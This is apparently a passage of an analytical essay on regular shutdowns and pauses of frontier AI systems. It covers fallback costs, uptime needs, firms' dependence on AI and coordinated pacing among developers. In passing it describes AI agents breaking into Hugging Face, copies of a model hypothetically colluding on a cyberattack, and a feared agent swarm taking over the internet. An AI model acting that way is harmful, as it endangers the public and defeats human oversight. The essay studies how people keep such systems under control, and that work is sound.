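The pauses were also too rare for staff to develop routines around them. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, though it appears not to have announced another pause since resuming training on 1 October. If it decided in advance which experiments to run during the next one and who would do what, it would gain some of the advantages of a regular shutdown without fixing a date.

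Anthropic has since adopted measures that don't depend on an incident. Its November delay was precautionary, and is the same one its prospectus described in October. UNN reports that the company has also postponed the full internal use of a frontier model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. A halt in public releases denies customers access to new models, but need not slow research, because staff may still be able to use them.

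The closest measure to a regular shutdown is Anthropic's new waiting period. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If the rule applied to a new model every six weeks, the newest model would be unavailable for capability research a third of the time, more than twice the downtime of a weekly day off.

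The loss would be much smaller than a third, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If they worked 90% as fast with it, the loss would be 3.3% by the fallback formula. They would also know about each wait in advance and would not yet have built their work around the new model. But because the previous model would keep running, the rule wouldn't prepare Anthropic to stop both models.

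## Why the cost may be lower early in deployment, and where it is not

Shutting down a dangerous AI system may cost less in the first year or so of its use than later. The most dangerous uses are then mostly the developer's internal research, which can wait. The staff did the work themselves until recently, an older model can still do much of it, and they learn something from each shutdown about a system they barely know. Of these points, Greenblatt argues only that research can tolerate downtime. The others follow from what lowers the cost of shutdowns, and people could dispute each of them.

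### Whether the early period is really cheaper

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) supports the claim about internal research. It recommends that developers quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges as AI speeds up their research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also came from an internal test. However, the early period can end on launch day. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public at launch, and the US government was worried enough to restrict it three days later. A developer can keep a new model inside the company for longer, as Anthropic has begun to do. The developer gives up sales, but it can stop the internal uses without affecting any customer.

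Research can wait unless it has a deadline. Safety research may have one, because it may need to be finished before the next, more dangerous model is built, but it can still wait if work on that model waits too. Suppose a safety team needs 300 days of the AI system's work to prepare for the next model, and another team needs 330 days to build it. Without stops, the safety team finishes 30 days early. If the developer stops the system one day in seven for both teams, they take 350 and 385 days, and the margin grows to 35 days. If the developer stops only the safety team's work, that team finishes 20 days late. It is also 20 days late if a competitor that never stops builds the next model in 330 days.

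It is less clear that people can still do the work without AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and METR had already struggled to find programmers who would do half their tasks without AI. In programming, the period when shutdowns would have caused little disruption may have ended before anyone began them regularly. But people still choose the projects and correct the agents' mistakes, so they probably know more about the work than the share of code suggests. Early shutdowns would also let them practise the parts they now leave to AI while they still remember how to do them.

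Good fallbacks were available in late 2026, at least for customers. In November, Zvi reported in his newsletter *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of general capability and trailed it by three points on another. That could change quickly. In the podcast episode *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt and the host, Dwarkesh, debate whether AI could go from human level to billions of far more capable systems within about a year. Dwarkesh has been sceptical because he expects shortages of computing power and data from human experts to hold progress back.

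If progress were that fast, fallbacks would quickly fall behind the newest model. When the speed-up doubles every six months, shutting down the newest model one day a week and using a three-month-old fallback instead causes a loss of 4.2%. If the speed-up doubled every month, a three-month-old fallback would work at one-eighth of the newest model's speed, and the loss would be 12.5%. A one-month-old fallback would reduce the loss to 7.1%, but it is more likely to be nearly as dangerous as the system it replaces.

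How much people can learn from an early stop also depends on the system. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares learning about their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models. Drills are worth holding even with a weak model, because they mostly test the staff, tools and users, and much of what people learn will apply to the next model.

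### Which uses can wait

The reader who replied to *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice* argues that uptime targets should differ between uses of AI, even uses of the same model. In this reader's view, everyday tools should aim for four or five nines wherever a short interruption blocks a lot of value, while research systems need far less, especially those that do AI research or improve themselves. The reader thinks some downtime in research systems is useful, because both deliberate stops and unexplained breakdowns can give people time to react.

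The table sorts four kinds of use by how long they can usually wait. The times are rough judgements.

| Use | Example | How long it can wait | What happens if the stop lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An agent compares two ways of training a model | Days | The result arrives late and may hold up other experiments |
| Office work | A system drafts a monthly sales report | Hours to a day or two | Staff write the report themselves or miss a deadline |
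| Customer service | A chatbot helps bank customers block stolen cards | Minutes | Thieves keep spending |
| Hospital or grid operation | A system adjusts the dose of a patient's medicine | Seconds to minutes | A wrong dose could injure the patient |

One organisation can have uses in several rows, so it makes more sense to sort by task than by industry. A hospital's billing letters, for example, can wait longer than an office report that the board needs this afternoon.

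Uptime of 99.999% allows about five minutes of downtime a year, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's services came close to that in the late-summer readings. A hospital that needs such reliability must already have a fallback. If the fallback works 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the AI system, the hospital can reach 99.99% uptime even with the AI system off 10% of the time. But it has to switch between them quickly. Uptime of 99.99% allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, so if the AI system is off for 36 separate days, each switch must take less than a minute and a half, even if the fallback never fails.

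This sorting doesn't help if staff suspect the model itself, since they have as much reason to distrust the copy in a hospital as the copy in a laboratory. They then have to switch the hospital to its fallback or accept the risk of leaving the model on.

### AI systems that defend against attacks

Stopping an AI system that defends computers against attack may be dangerous. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded Anthropic's models back during the June withdrawal. Attackers could wait for an announced drill or, if they learned what triggers a shutdown, cause one themselves and attack while the system was down.

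Staff have to compare the danger of stopping with the danger of carrying on. Let *p* be the chance that the defending system has turned against its users, and *H* the damage it would then do during the investigation if they left it running. Let *a* be the chance of an outside attack that succeeds only because the system is off, and *B* the damage from that attack. Stopping is safer if

*p* × *H* > *a* × *B*.

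Suppose *p* is 1%, *H* is $1 billion, *a* is 5% and *B* is $100 million. The expected damage is $10 million if staff leave the system on and $5 million if they stop it, so they should stop it. If *a* were 15%, stopping would cost $15 million, so they should leave it on. Nobody will know these numbers precisely during an emergency, but a developer can estimate them in advance and reduce *a* by preparing a fallback.

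Older security tools could be part of that fallback. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that helps firms monitor AI agents, says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* that existing defences still work against attacks that use AI, although the attacks come faster. A developer running a drill could also keep the date secret, switch off the defending systems a few at a time, and have human experts on duty.

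### How firms come to depend on AI

When a firm first adopts an AI system, its employees might ask it for drafts and finish the work themselves. If the system stops, they can write the drafts too. Later, the firm may have one agent take orders, another check stock and a third book deliveries, with no employee following an order from start to finish. Shutting down the agents then halts all of this work, and the people who used to do it may have moved to other jobs or left the firm.

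Employees who remain get out of practice, and new ones may never learn to work without AI. A junior developer in the South Korean study, for example, said he could not find a bug without a language model.

The firm may also drop its fallback, because it has to maintain the fallback all year and rarely needs it. Suppose a fallback saves half the output that the firm would otherwise lose during a stop, and keeping it ready costs 1% of output. If the AI system is down 0.5% of the time, the fallback saves only 0.25% of output and isn't worth keeping. A firm that has experienced only ordinary outages may therefore be unprepared for a long shutdown.

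The next table applies the fallback formula to an invented firm at three stages, with the AI shut down one day in seven. The last column compares the work lost in a year with the firm's annual output before it had AI.

| Stage | Speed with the system (*s*) | Speed with the fallback (*v*) | Share of the work taken over (*c*) | Output lost | Lost work, relative to a year's output before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
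| Staff use AI as an assistant | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 2.9% | 6% |
| Agents do most of the work | 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 8.6% | 43% |
| The firm has dropped its fallback model, and staff are out of practice | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 13.8% | 138% |

By this formula, the firm can't lose more than 14.3% of its output, but the amount of work it loses keeps growing. At the last stage, it loses more work each year than it produced in a year before it had AI. It is still far better off than it was then, so it has little reason to stop using AI.

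### Whether shutdowns slow dependence

Regular shutdowns could slow this process by giving firms a reason to stay prepared. In the example above, a system that was down 10% of the time would make the fallback worth 5% of output, well above its cost of 1%. Employees would also regularly practice working without the system, unless the firm sent them home during shutdowns.

Firms could instead accept the losses from shutdowns and become just as dependent on AI as they would have without them. For example, a hypothetical firm could either hand all its work to AI agents or keep its staff involved. It would produce nothing during a shutdown if it handed everything over, but would work 1.2 times as fast as it did before it had AI if it kept its staff involved.

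Suppose that on normal days the firm would work 2.1 times as fast as before AI with agents alone, and twice as fast with its staff involved. Without shutdowns, it would choose agents alone. With one day off in seven, its average speed would be 1.80 times the pre-AI level with agents alone and 1.89 times with staff involved, so it would do better to keep its staff involved. But if it worked ten times as fast on normal days with agents alone and only four times as fast with staff involved, the averages would be 8.6 and 3.6, and it would use agents alone despite the shutdowns.

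Shutdowns therefore slow dependence mainly where full automation is only slightly better than people working with AI. With the very powerful systems Greenblatt has in mind, shutdowns would probably mostly reduce output without slowing dependence much, although firms would still learn how to stop and restart safely. A developer could check this by measuring the share of normal work that people and fallback models complete in each shutdown drill. If that share keeps falling, dependence is growing despite the drills.

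### Rules that would require a safe fallback

Firms may also underinvest in fallbacks because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe, while they and the developer keep most of the profit from running the system. Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require providers of widely used AI services to have a tested way of switching to something weaker and safer, much as hospitals must have backup power.

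The proposal gives the example of a company that uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks. OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are planning an attack together. It notifies its customers and sends their cyberdefence requests to GPT-4, with prompts adapted to the older model. OpenAI becomes stricter about attempts to get around its safeguards, and the company's human security experts provide extra monitoring. OpenAI restores GPT-5 after it has stopped the threat, analysed it and made repairs. OpenAI and its customer chose and tested all these steps in advance.

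The proposal largely leaves open what the fallback should be in other cases. A weaker model might be too inaccurate to set a medicine dose, so a hospital might need older equipment and staff who can use it. Paying for both would reduce the savings from adopting AI. Regulators could limit this cost by applying the rule only where a shutdown might injure people or interrupt essential services.

Warnings about unprepared users became common in 2026. In October, after members of Congress had introduced several shutdown bills, *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) said that a forced shutdown could disrupt daily operations worldwide and that organisations needed a plan. IT Brew adds that a shutdown could interrupt critical services, and that it may be unclear whether the software vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to order one. Rebholz compares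 a universal AI kill switch to trying to shut down the whole internet.

These warnings are stronger arguments against suddenly shutting everything down than against practised stops of particular uses. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to list all their agents and divide them into small groups whose access they can revoke separately. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, recommends passwords and permissions that expire after a set time. If a person had to renew them, a forgotten agent would stop when they expired.

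### Stopping alone and stopping together

A developer that stops alone loses work and also loses ground to its competitors. Suppose it leads a rival by three months of progress, and both advance at the same pace while their systems are running. If the leader shuts its systems down one day in seven and loses a full seventh of its progress, the rival catches up after 21 months. If the leader loses only 5.4% of its progress, as METR's main estimate of AI's effect at Anthropic implies, the rival needs more than four and a half years. If both stop one day in seven, the leader stays ahead.

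NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote in an essay on 30 November that it had paused its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the essay called for shared standards so that cautious laboratories would not be at a disadvantage.

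Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but each has a reason to continue. However, a developer may benefit from short stops even if no competitor stops. If stopping for ten days a year to investigate suspicions avoided a single pause like OpenAI's 11 days in September, the developer would lose slightly less time overall. Stopping one day a week is harder to justify this way, because it takes 52 days a year.

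The idea of a shared rule predates the pauses of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing* discussed how developers could pause together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all the leading laboratories to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation before an international agreement may be good. Amodei notes that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination because of legal obstacles.

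Inspectors could probably check a rule on regular shutdowns more easily than a limit on progress, since they can see whether a system is running but may disagree about how capable it is. The rule would still affect developers unequally. A company with a good fallback and a long queue of experiments would lose less than one without them, and companies outside the rule would lose nothing.

### Whether slower research is a cost

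All these calculations treat lost research as a cost, but many people who build AI think slower progress could be a benefit. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

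The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down later, not a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* adds that the signatories disagree with one another. The letter is therefore evidence of support for having the ability to slow down, and regular shutdowns would help companies practise doing so.

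Amodei, who signed the letter, went further in his September essay. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two to make models safe before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his uses for the time, including better day-to-day operations, more testing, and research into what happens inside the models.

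Shutting down once a week would provide only a small part of that time. If critical capabilities were two years away, losing a full seventh of research progress would delay them by four months, and losing 5.4% would delay them by about six weeks. Substitution is a drawback for anyone who wants slower progress, because research that continues during a shutdown reduces the delay. A developer could get more benefit from the same downtime by stopping work on new capabilities and letting safety research continue.

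Opponents of a slowdown mostly argue that rivals would carry on. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump also refused, and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

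Delaying medical research also means that some people die before a cure is found. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In his second essay, in November, he rejected a full pause partly because of such benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Altman similarly says in Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) that progress should be slower than it could be but shouldn't stop, and that monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. Regular shutdowns would similarly slow research, as a side effect of checking that it is safe.

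Others consider these measures far too weak. Anthropic's new waiting period lasts 14 days, but Amodei recommended 60 to 90, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If a new model arrived every six weeks, a 60-day wait would keep capability researchers at least one model behind, and a 90-day wait at least two. Häggström (2026) wants developers to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines dangerous capabilities arriving six generations after AI begins to improve itself, in which case six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

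In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi thinks the American lead over China is large enough that the fear of being overtaken is not a strong objection. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, his reasons must be the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, rather than competition.
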